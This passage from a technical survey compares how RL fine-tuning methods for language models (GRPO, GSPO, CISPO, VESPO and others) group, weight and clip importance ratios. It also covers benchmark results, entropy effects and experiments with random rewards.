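| CTPO | 65.0 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 58.8 |

CTPO scored slightly below GSPO on BRUMO and 3.5 points below GRPO on HMMT. With fixed limits, its average was only 0.2 points above GSPO's, so on this model nearly all of the gain over GSPO came with the widening limits. About three quarters of the difference between the two versions of CTPO comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 answers per problem, which reduces the noise in each model's score, but they report no repeat training runs with different random seeds. A second run might give a noticeably different gap between the two versions.

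### Windows and segments

The simplest way to form groups is to cut the response every $W$ tokens and take the geometric mean of the token ratios in each piece. Zeng points out in *Adaptive Granularity Importance Sampling for Policy Optimization* that a window of one token gives GRPO's ratio, and a window as long as the response gives GSPO's. Zeng proposes such windows for speech models, where the grouping has a physical justification. At 50 tokens per second, five tokens cover a tenth of a second, about the length of a phoneme, and neighbouring tokens describe the same continuous sound. Text has no such unit of fixed length, so a window could easily end halfway through an equation.

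*Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses overlapping windows instead. It replaces each token's ratio with a weighted geometric mean of that ratio and those of the next few tokens, on the assumption that a single decision, such as defining a variable, usually takes several tokens. In the best setting found, a window of five tokens, the token's own ratio gets about 82 percent of the weight, so the method is much closer to token-level weighting than the window size suggests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 percent, compared with 81.7 for the best token-level baseline, a difference of four problems.

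Lai-Dang and Shin (2026), in *HISPO*, let the model's uncertainty determine where segments end. Their measure is *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when one token is almost certain. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Record the behaviour policy's entropy at every position of the response.
2. Smooth the values with a moving average, in which each new value has a weight of 0.1.
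3. Find the local peaks that lie in the top 40 percent of the response's smoothed values.
4. Keep only peaks that are the highest in their 64-token neighbourhood, and end a segment at each.
5. Give all tokens in a segment the geometric mean of their ratios, and clip the segment as a unit.
6. Divide the response's advantage among its segments, with somewhat more for segments of higher average entropy, and then evenly among the tokens in each segment.

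The update therefore includes or excludes all the tokens between two peaks as a group. This makes sense if uncertain tokens mark transitions between reasoning steps. However, Lai-Dang and Shin did not compare their boundaries with random or evenly spaced ones, and they acknowledge that the boundaries may not be meaningful.

Step 6 gives two segments with equal entropy equal shares of the advantage whatever their lengths, so each token in a 64-token segment gets three times the weight of a token in a 192-token segment. This happens even on fresh data, when every ratio is 1. HISPO therefore differs from GSPO in how it weights parts of a response as well as in how it corrects for off-policy data, which complicates any comparison between the two.

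In the main experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, HISPO beat the strongest baseline on all six mathematics benchmarks by an average of 2.0 points in Pass@8, an estimate of how often at least one of eight answers is correct. The evidence was weaker when Lai-Dang and Shin sampled new answers from the selected HISPO and GSPO models. HISPO's average lead over GSPO was then 1.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 4.2, and its lead in the accuracy of individual answers was 0.25 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.0. These intervals don't include the variation between training runs. Results also depended on the neighbourhood size in step 4. In a smaller comparison on three benchmarks, with four answers per problem, HISPO beat GSPO's Pass@4 of 52.1 with a neighbourhood of 64 tokens but fell below it with 32 or 128.

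### Groups of equally uncertain tokens

*ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses entropy, but it groups tokens whose entropies fall in the same range, so an uncertain token near the start of a response can share a ratio with one near the end. Each group gets its own geometric mean, and groups with higher entropy get a wider clipping range. This assumes that the reasoning can branch at uncertain tokens, so their probabilities need more room to change, while those of confident tokens should change less.

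Suppose 200 tokens in a 1,000-token response are uncertain and have an average log-ratio of 0.05, while the other 800 are predictable and have ratios of exactly 1. GSPO averages over all 1,000 and gives every token a ratio of 1.01. ESPO gives the uncertain tokens 1.05 and the predictable ones 1. Averaging the groups separately keeps the predictable tokens from diluting a change at the uncertain ones. However, ESPO's objective gives each group the same total weight, so each uncertain token in this example counts about four times as much as a predictable one before any correction.

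ESPO's weight would be easier to interpret without the root in its geometric mean. If the entropy threshold is fixed in advance, the product of the ratios at uncertain positions is the exact importance weight for a hybrid policy that follows the current policy where the model is uncertain and the behaviour policy elsewhere. This hybrid would be close to the current policy if the probabilities of predictable tokens had hardly changed. Taking the root lowers the variance, but the result is no longer an exact importance weight for the hybrid.

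On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, ESPO averaged 42.5 percent over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.4 for GSPO. CISPO, which caps each token-level ratio but still uses the capped value to weight the token's gradient, came closest at 41.1. On the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, ESPO led CISPO by only 0.1 points. When Sheng and colleagues removed the groups from ESPO on the largest model, its average fell to 32.4, and when they used fixed clipping ranges, it fell to about 35. Removing the groups changes the ratios, the clipping and the relative weights of tokens all at once, so the first drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

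### Turns as actions

For agents, the turn is a more natural unit. An agent alternates between writing text and receiving a response from its environment, such as search results or program output. The environment reacts only to the complete message, so one can treat the whole turn as an action. With turns as actions, *SeeUPO* (2026) formally distinguishes single-turn from multi-turn tasks. A single-turn task is one choice with one reward, while a multi-turn task is a sequence of such choices with real changes of state between them.

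*Workflow-R1* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that calls a series of tools to answer questions. Each turn consists of reasoning and the tool call that follows, and all its tokens share the geometric mean of their ratios. Clipping keeps or removes the whole turn, so the method cannot reinforce a tool call while discarding the reasoning that led to it. Every turn still receives the same advantage, because the method does not estimate which turns helped. It also averages over turns, which gives a token in a short turn more weight than a token in a long one.

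Workflow-R1's method improved only slightly on GSPO. Without a search tool, it scored 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher on all four question-answering datasets in the comparison. With search, it scored up to 1.1 points higher on three of them, but on the fourth it scored 43.5 percent and GSPO scored 45.7. The runs lasted only 38 steps, and with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a turn's average token would have to change in probability by about 20 percent before clipping removed the turn. Clipping by turn may therefore have rarely affected the results.

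Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, multiply the ratios within a turn instead of averaging them. For token $i$ of turn $k$, the unclipped update is

$$\Big(\prod_{j\in\text{turn }k}\rho_{k,j}\Big)\,A_{k,i}\,g_{k,i}.$$

All tokens in the turn share the product, but each has its own advantage $A_{k,i}$ from a value model. Like GSPO-token, the method uses a stop-gradient to keep the token advantages from being averaged together.

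The turn-level product corrects the full distribution over what the model writes in a turn, but it omits the ratios of all other turns. In an agent run of ten turns with 200 tokens each, token-level weighting omits the ratios of the other 1,999 tokens for each token, and the turn-level product restores 199 of them, or about a tenth. The added variance is modest at this length. With a divergence of 0.001 per token, the same simple formula as before gives the weight a variance of 0.22 for a turn and 6.4 for the whole run.

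Ren and colleagues prove that, under the same limits on policy change, their guarantee for token-level ratios has an error term that their guarantee for turn-level ratios lacks. The proof compares worst-case bounds and doesn't account for the extra variance of the product. They also examined the value model's predictions in one run of a search agent, where differences between turns made up 89.5 percent of the variation within a typical run. This is good support for assigning credit by turn, but it provides little evidence about importance ratios, because large changes in expected reward needn't coincide with large differences between the policies.

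*AT²PO* (2026) also uses a turn-level ratio, which it combines with a search over alternative turns, and *Turn-PPO* (2025) computes both advantages and clipping per turn. But Hu and colleagues' *FlashREINFORCE*, also for agents, keeps the token-level ratio because products over a long run are too noisy, and relies on limiting the difference between the policies. A turn-level product falls between a single-token ratio and a product over the whole run, and whether its noise is tolerable depends mainly on how long the turns are.

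### Mixing token and sequence ratios

Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, don't define a new group. Their method, DHPO, averages GRPO's ratio with GSPO's:

$$m_{i,t}=w_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}+(1-w_{i,t})\,s_i.$$

One version sets $w_{i,t}$ to 0.5 throughout. The other increases it with the current policy's entropy, so a token's own ratio counts more, relative to the ratio shared across the response, when entropy is high. This assumes that local differences in the ratio are mostly noise except where entropy is high.

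Since $s_i$ is almost always close to 1 in long responses, the fixed version moves each token-level ratio about halfway to 1. A ratio of 1.2 becomes about 1.1, and an outlier of 50 becomes about 25.5. The mixture makes outliers smaller but also removes half of the token-level correction. DHPO never uses the full-sequence ratio, so it does not correct for the rest of the response either.

DHPO clips the two ratios separately before mixing them. If a token in a successful response has a token-level ratio above the limit, that ratio stops contributing to the update, but the sequence-level ratio usually still does. The token then keeps about half of its update, whereas GRPO would remove all of it. In a failed response, this clipping does not limit a high token-level ratio, so the outlier of 50 would keep its mixed weight of 25.5. Separate clipping gave smoother training than a single clipping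 range for the mixture, but about the same final accuracy.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the entropy-guided mixture averaged 59.7 percent over seven benchmarks and the fixed mixture 59.2, compared with 54.8 for GRPO and 55.4 for GSPO. Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization reached 58.7, so most of the improvement over GRPO was available without mixing. The entropy-guided mixture scored higher than the fixed one on the smallest and largest models, but on the 4-billion-parameter model it scored 54.3 and the fixed one 55.4.

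### Reshaping the full-sequence ratio

*VESPO* treats the whole response as one action, as GSPO does, but starts from the full product $W=\rho_{1:H}$ and takes no root. To limit the variance, it looks for a distribution $Q$ over responses that stays close to the behaviour policy $\mu$, leans towards the current policy, and keeps the average of $W$ below a limit $C$:

$$\min_Q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\mu)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log W]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[W]\le C.$$

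Adding the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(Q/\mu)=\alpha\log W-\lambda W+\text{constant}$. Responses sampled from $\mu$ therefore need a weight proportional to $W^\alpha e^{-\lambda W}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0$, this weight is the ordinary full-sequence ratio.

In training, the algorithm does the following for each response:

1. Add the log-ratios of its tokens to get $\log W$.
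2. Compute the weight $\phi(W)=W^{a}e^{b(1-W)}$, with $a=2$ and $b=3$ if the advantage is positive, and $a=3$ and $b=2$ if it is negative.
3. Multiply the gradient of every token by this weight and by the shared advantage, treating the weight as a constant.

| Full-sequence ratio $W$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, positive advantage | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
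| Weight, negative advantage | 0.006 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.04 |

To represent the current policy, an importance weight would make a successful response that has become five times as likely count five times as much, but under this method it hardly counts at all. The method works more like a gradual version of clipping. It keeps responses whose probability has changed little and gradually reduces the weight of the rest, on the assumption that a response far from $W=1$ in either direction is too unreliable to learn from. With a divergence of 0.01 per token, only about 15 percent of successful 1,000-token responses would keep more than a fifth of their weight.

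The derivation justifies the general shape of the weight but not the numbers, which the developers chose by experiment. The update also no longer corresponds to a single distribution $Q$, because the numbers differ for positive and negative advantages.

The results are the strongest of any method here. In the experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the developers varied how many updates they made from each batch, and took the best checkpoint of each run. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was:

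| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 61.8 |

VESPO led by about 10 points even with four updates per batch, so its advantage can't come only from tolerating very stale data. Engine mismatch, which affects mixture-of-experts models at any level of staleness, may account for part of it. The lead was much smaller on smaller models without experts, and on Qwen3-8B-Base VESPO tied with Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization, the Qwen team's token-level method, at 60.9.

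The developers also tried taking the root of $W$, as GSPO does, and training collapsed after about 350 steps. They conclude that length normalisation causes long responses to dominate the update. Another explanation is that the root gives every response a weight of about 1, which removes the filter. Unlike GSPO, this version has no narrow clipping range to replace it.

### Conflicting baselines

The papers on ESPO, DHPO and VESPO all train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and test it on AIME 2024, which makes it possible to compare their baselines:

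| Source | GSPO | CISPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 28.1 | 37.1 | 40.2 |
| Min and colleagues | 25.3 | 17.7 | 34.4 |
| *VESPO* | 43.3 | 25.5 | 59.6 |

CISPO beats GSPO by 9 points in the first row and loses by 8 and 18 in the other two. The first two papers share some authors and a training dataset, but Sheng and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens in training, while Min and colleagues allowed only 4,096 and used larger batches. If such settings can reverse the order of two baselines, a lead of a few points in one setup is weak evidence that a grouping is better in general.

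The geometric mean also gave lower accuracy on held-out problems than token-level ratios in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), as did using no ratios. The test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 16. All three versions penalized the model for moving away from a slowly changing copy of itself, and penalized each token for the divergence that followed it in the response. This penalty on later divergence partly replaces longer products of ratios, so the result may not carry over to plain GRPO.

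### What open-weight developers use

Published production recipes also differ in the unit over which they compute ratios. The Qwen team has worked with both GSPO and token-level ratios, and the developers of Solar Open 2 kept token-level ratios. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on the agent model ROME, describes a baseline that compares the training and generating software token by token and masks individual tokens. The report also compares token-level, chunk-level and sentence-level ratios, and identifies chunks as the natural unit of an agent's interactions.

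*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open-weight model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a training method that filters samples instead of weighting them by ratios. The method is inspired by Metropolis independence sampling, a statistical technique that accepts or rejects samples. It discards samples that are too far from the current policy and treats the rest as if the current policy had produced them. In a comparison over about 5,000 training steps, the size of the gradient fluctuated much less than with PPO. The responses that pass the filter still appear as often as the behaviour policy produced them, so the remaining bias depends on what the filter removes.

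A developer can also use one unit for weighting and another for masking. Token-level clipping does not limit small changes that compound across a response. If each of 2,000 tokens has a ratio of 0.998, every token falls within the usual clipping limits, but the response is only 0.018 times as likely as before. A mask applied to whole responses can remove it, while token-level ratios weight the tokens in the remaining responses.

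## How clipping removes tokens and whole responses from the update

In GRPO and GSPO the ratio serves two purposes. It weights a token's gradient, and it determines whether the token gets a gradient at all. The second rule comes from PPO, whose objective takes the smaller of two terms:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big).$$

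GRPO uses the token-level ratio for $\rho$, and GSPO uses the length-normalised sequence ratio. PPO uses a single $\varepsilon$ for both clipping limits, but many later methods set the two limits separately.

### Which limit applies

With a positive advantage, the smaller term is $A\min(\rho,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$. When $\rho$ is below the upper limit, this term grows with it, so the update makes the token more likely. Above the limit, the term equals $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A$, which doesn't depend on the model's weights, so its gradient is zero. A negative advantage reverses the order of the two terms, so the smaller one becomes $A\max(\rho,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})$, whose gradient is zero when $\rho$ is below the lower limit.

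A token therefore contributes $\rho A g$ or nothing, where $g$ is its log-probability gradient:

| Advantage | Ratio below the range | Ratio inside | Ratio above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | kept | kept | removed |
| Negative | removed | kept | kept |

Clipping removes a token from the update only when its probability has already moved far in the direction the advantage favours. If a token in a successful response has become much less likely, its gradient stays, because the update would raise the token's probability again.

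Ratios can still leave the clipping range. Clipping uses the ratio from before each update, so a single large step can push it past the limit. The token's probability can then keep rising, because gradients from other tokens change the same weights. Clipping also has no effect in the first update on fresh data, when every ratio is 1 apart from differences between the sampling and training engines.

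### One response under both rules

Take the earlier response with token-level ratios 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.85, and the limits from the original GSPO experiment. GRPO's range there was 0.8 to 1.27, and GSPO's was 0.9997 to 1.0004. The response's length-normalised ratio is 1.035. Leaving aside the common division by length, the weights on the tokens' gradients are:

| Method | Advantage | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
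|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | positive | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| GRPO | negative | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| GSPO | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSPO | negative | 1.035 | 1.035 | 1.035 | 1.035 |

If the response succeeded, GRPO drops only the first token, while GSPO drops all four. If it failed, neither method drops anything, since no ratio is below its lower limit. With the inverse ratios (0.67, 1.11, 1.0 and 1.18), GRPO would drop the first token of a failed response, GSPO would drop the whole failed response, and both would keep everything in a successful one.

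GSPO's limits were meant for responses much longer than four tokens, but even in a long response, a single token can cause GSPO to discard all the others. Suppose one token in a successful response of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The length-normalised ratio is then $1.5^{1/1000}\approx1.00041$, just above the limit, so GSPO discards all 1,000 tokens. If the response had 2,000 tokens, the length-normalised ratio would stay within the limit and GSPO would keep them all.

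GSPO's fixed clipping range is therefore stricter for short responses. The table below gives the equivalent limits on the full-sequence ratio and an estimate of how often clipping would remove a response. The estimate assumes a chi-squared divergence of 0.0001 per token, which gives the log-ratios a variance of about 0.0001 and a mean of about −0.00005. It also assumes that the log-ratios are uncorrelated and that the ratios are unrelated to the reward.

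| Tokens | Full-sequence ratio at the limits | Successful responses removed | Failed responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 and 1.04 | 33% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 and 1.49 | 8% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 and 55 | almost none | 0.6% |

This is only a rough calculation, but the trend with length follows from the averaging. Random deviations cancel more completely over a long response, so the geometric mean of its token ratios stays closer to 1. Failed responses are easier to remove because the lower limit is tighter and log-ratios average slightly below zero under the behaviour policy.

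### What the clipping rates measure

GSPO trained more efficiently than GRPO although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower efficiency to noise in its gradients. Adjusting the clipping ranges didn't close the gap between the two methods' clipping rates.

The two clipping rates measure different things, however. GRPO clips a token when that token's own probability has changed a lot, while GSPO clips every token in a discarded response, and most of those tokens have ratios near 1. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so discarding a 3,000-token response removes only one reward comparison from the update. Clipping one token from each of 3,000 responses removes the same number of tokens but affects 3,000 comparisons. GSPO can therefore clip a large fraction of tokens and still learn efficiently, whether or not GRPO's gradients are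 noisy.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO usually clips less than 1 percent of tokens, and never clipped more than 0.2 percent in the paper's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The clipped tokens are the ones whose probabilities have changed by the largest factor in recent updates, and they tend to be rare.

### Why rare tokens reach the upper limit first

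The ratio measures relative change, so an unlikely token reaches the upper limit after a smaller absolute increase in probability than a likely one. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities 0.01 and 0.9. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the first reaches the limit at 0.012. The second would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies to that token or to any other that starts above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83.

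Rare tokens also reach the clipping limit sooner. A language model computes probabilities by exponentiating each token's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 0.2 to the rare token's score raises its probability from 0.01 to about 0.0122, a ratio of 1.22, which is over the limit. Adding 0.2 to the common token's score raises its probability from 0.9 to 0.917, a ratio of 1.02. The common token gains more than seven times as much probability, but only the rare token is clipped.

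The upper clipping limit slows the spread of a new behaviour that begins with an unlikely word. If the limit held exactly, a token would need at least 22 rounds of sampling to rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, even if it was rewarded in every round. In the *DAPO* runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, as expected.

The developers had noticed that the model's entropy fell quickly during ordinary PPO and GRPO training, until some groups of sampled responses were nearly identical. This *entropy collapse* hinders GRPO because a group whose responses all get the same reward has no advantage to learn from. They raised $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28, which would shorten those 22 rounds to 16, and left $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2. They argue that widening the lower limit too would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero,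 so that the model could no longer sample them.

The wider limit kept entropy higher but had little effect on accuracy. The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 updates per round of sampling and added their techniques one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30 percent on AIME 2024. Excluding truncated responses raised the score to 36, the wider limit raised it to 38, and the complete recipe reached 50. Because the gains are cumulative, the two-point increase is weak evidence of the limit's separate effect. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a different project also used the wider limit and found that it helped retain entropy.

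### Capping the weight but keeping the gradient

CISPO, a method from the company MiniMax, limits the ratio without removing any tokens. For each token it maximises

$$\operatorname{sg}\big[\min(\rho,\varepsilon_{\max})\big]\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator from GSPO-token. The gradient is $\min(\rho,\varepsilon_{\max})\,A\,g$, which is never zero unless the advantage or $g$ is. Here $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the cap itself, not a distance from 1. With a cap of 1.27, the four tokens of the example would get weights 1.27, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.85 whatever the sign of the advantage.

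Unlike PPO's rule, CISPO keeps raising the probability of a rare token in a successful response after the token's ratio passes the limit, so nothing in the objective stops the rise until the developers sample new responses. In a failed response, where the advantage is negative, CISPO reduces a ratio of 50 to the cap, while PPO's rule leaves it unchanged.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared GSPO, CISPO and DAPO's version of clipping as part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with responses up to eight updates old. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts each. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate $R_C$ as a function of compute $C$:

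$$R_C=R_0+\frac{R_\infty-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $R_\infty$ is the ceiling the run would eventually approach, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. A larger $B$ means a steeper rise.

In a first comparison, starting from a GRPO-like baseline, both GSPO and CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's clipping. CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training, so Khatri and colleagues included it in their final recipe, ScaleRL. They then tested each component of ScaleRL by reverting it to its baseline version and training again for 16,000 GPU-hours. But in this test, DAPO's clipping reached a similar ceiling to CISPO. The remaining difference was speed, with $B=2.01$ for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO's clipping. A run therefore reaches nine-tenths of its total gain at about 3.0 times the midpoint compute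 with CISPO and 3.5 times with DAPO's clipping.

Three repeat runs of ScaleRL gave an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling, a figure few papers on these methods report. The large gap in the first comparison had therefore mostly disappeared once the rest of the recipe was in place. Numerical precision may be one reason. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and Khatri and colleagues note that this fix particularly helps GRPO- and DAPO-style losses. So some of DAPO's early deficit may have come from inaccurate ratios rather than the clipping rule. Khatri and colleagues still prefer CISPO because its results depend much less on the exact clipping limit.

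CISPO and GSPO differed only marginally in this comparison, which used far more compute than the conflicting baselines of the previous section and a fitted curve instead of a single score. This suggests that those conflicts may matter less than they seem. The paper prints GSPO's ratio without the length root. This may be shorthand, but the ratio would behave very differently with and without the root.

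### How each limit changes entropy

*DAPO* explains the upper limit intuitively. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this explanation in a theorem that covers both limits.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. If an update raises the rare token's probability to 0.12, the entropy rises to 0.367. Clipping the rare token at the upper limit prevents further updates of this kind, so entropy ends up lower than it would without clipping. The lower limit instead preserves entropy, because it stops updates that would make an unlikely token in a failed response even less likely.

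For one token position, let $u=-\log\pi(v)-H$ be the amount by which token $v$ is more surprising than average, where $H$ is the entropy at that position. Park and colleagues show that, to first order in the size of a natural-gradient step (an idealised update that multiplies the probabilities directly), clipping changes the entropy in proportion to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,u\mid\text{low}\big]-p_{\text{high}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,u\mid\text{high}\big].$$

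Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a token from the current policy has a ratio below or above the range, respectively, and each average is over the corresponding tokens. If the clipped tokens are rarer than average, $u$ is mostly positive, so the first term raises entropy and the second lowers it.

That condition fits pretrained language models, which usually put most of their probability on one token, but it doesn't hold for every policy. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training and 92 percent after 360 steps. In a network with random initial weights, whose predictions are close to uniform, clipping left entropy roughly constant.

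The theorems assume a separate adjustable score for every token after every prefix, which real models lack. To check the result under ordinary training, the researchers made one normal update, copied the full model and optimiser state, and made the second update four times from that copy, with neither limit, only the lower, only the upper, or both. Adding the lower limit raised the average entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and adding the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. The four updates differed only in clipping, so these changes can be attributed to it. The upper limit had the larger effect, which explains why symmetric limits tend to reduce entropy overall.

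Over a whole training run, clipping isn't the only influence. With correct rewards, entropy fell even without an upper limit, because the model learned to avoid wrong answers. Still, the choice of limits affected the variety of solutions. In three runs per setting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages over four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Clipping | At least one of 32 answers correct | Accuracy of single answers |
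|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Removing the upper clipping limit made the model more likely to get at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, but its typical answer was no better. A grid of 15 settings on the smaller model showed the same pattern. Entropy was strongly related to success within 32 attempts but not clearly related to the quality of the typical answer.

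All of this concerns token-level clipping. GSPO clips whole responses, removing common and rare tokens together, so it doesn't single out rare tokens in the same way. It might still affect entropy by removing unusual responses, but the theorem doesn't show whether it does.

### Do random rewards work through clipping?

If clipping favours what a model already tends to do, it might change behaviour even when the reward carries no information. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen-Math models improved greatly on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, after training on random rewards. Several other model families did not improve nearly as much. According to Chen and colleagues, Shao's group attributed the gains to upper clipping, which lets high-probability tokens gain more probability than low-probability ones. On this view, training reinforced useful habits that the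 Qwen-Math models already had.

Clipping pushes the update in a consistent direction even when the rewards are random. Suppose each response gets an advantage of $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Without clipping, the average update is zero. If the ratio is clipped at 0.8 and 1.2, a token whose ratio is 1.3 loses its positive updates but keeps its negative ones, so its average weight is $-0.65$. A token whose ratio is 0.7 keeps only its positive updates, so its average weight is $+0.35$. Rare tokens can be pushed either way, but a token that starts with probability 0.9 can only be pushed up, because its ratio can never exceed 1.11.

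In December 2025, Chen and colleagues disputed that clipping produces these gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards several times with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also trained a version of Llama-8B distilled from a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

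They support this with a calculation that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is less persuasive than the training runs, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero while the correction keeps pushing in the same direction. Over hundreds of updates, the correction could still have the larger effect.

Their account of entropy agrees with Park's. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, which suggests that lower entropy doesn't cause the gains. Park's group likewise found that clipped training on random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, although earlier work had found clear benefits only in the Qwen models.

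Chen and colleagues propose instead that when rewards are assigned by coin toss, stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct responses lose compared with accurate grading, and show that it averages $n(G-n)/G$ for $n$ correct responses in a group of $G$. This damage shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. But $n(G-n)/G$ is also the total advantage that accurate grading would give those responses, so random rewards remove all of it on average. The formula can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model would improve.

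Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the dependence on the model more directly. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published many stages of its training, on synthetic arithmetic problems with coin-toss rewards. The checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining gained 4.3 points on average, and the checkpoint trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more curated data gained 26.8. Half of the eight runs from that later checkpoint rose from 13.5 percent to between 59 and 77.5 percent. The effect was erratic across twelve checkpoints from this second phase of training, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

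In another experiment, both checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more regardless of which one had written the responses. It gained 4.5 points against 0.6 in one case and 13.7 against 2.9 in the other. The number of rewarded wrong answers was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never went above 23 percent.

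Clipping almost never occurred in these experiments. In one set of 55 runs, no token's ratio left the range of 0.8 to 1.2 in any of 27,500 updates, and scores still improved. In the newer runs, about 0.24 percent of updates contained a token outside that range. Mao and colleagues also point out that Shao's group had occasionally seen strong runs without clipping. Together with the unclipped Qwen runs, this makes it very unlikely that clipping is necessary for random rewards to improve a score. Clipping could still contribute in runs where it occurs more often.

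What the models learned is less clear. Fifteen of the random-reward runs at the twelve later checkpoints finished at or above 50 percent under a lenient scorer, which could fall back on the last number in a response. All fifteen fell below 50 percent under a strict scorer that required the requested answer line, and eleven scored zero. The models gave more correct numbers under the lenient scorer, but some of the improvement may come from how they wrote and ended their answers. Oertell and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2025. Random rewards gave no consistent improvement in their experiments, and they attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers evaluated the models.

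### Clipping without the ratio weight

The GSPO experiment changed the weights and the clipping together. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, separated these two uses of the ratio, though only at the token level. Let $M$ be 1 if the clipping rule keeps a token and 0 if it removes it. They compared three updates for each token, using the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage:

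- $\rho\,M\,A\,g$, with both clipping and the ratio weight
- $M\,A\,g$, with clipping alone
- $A\,g$, with neither, which is plain REINFORCE

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with varying staleness. With limits of 0.2, the first two updates and GRPO all performed almost identically. Plain REINFORCE collapsed. A tool-use task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results. Training in these tests therefore required clipping but not the ratio weight.

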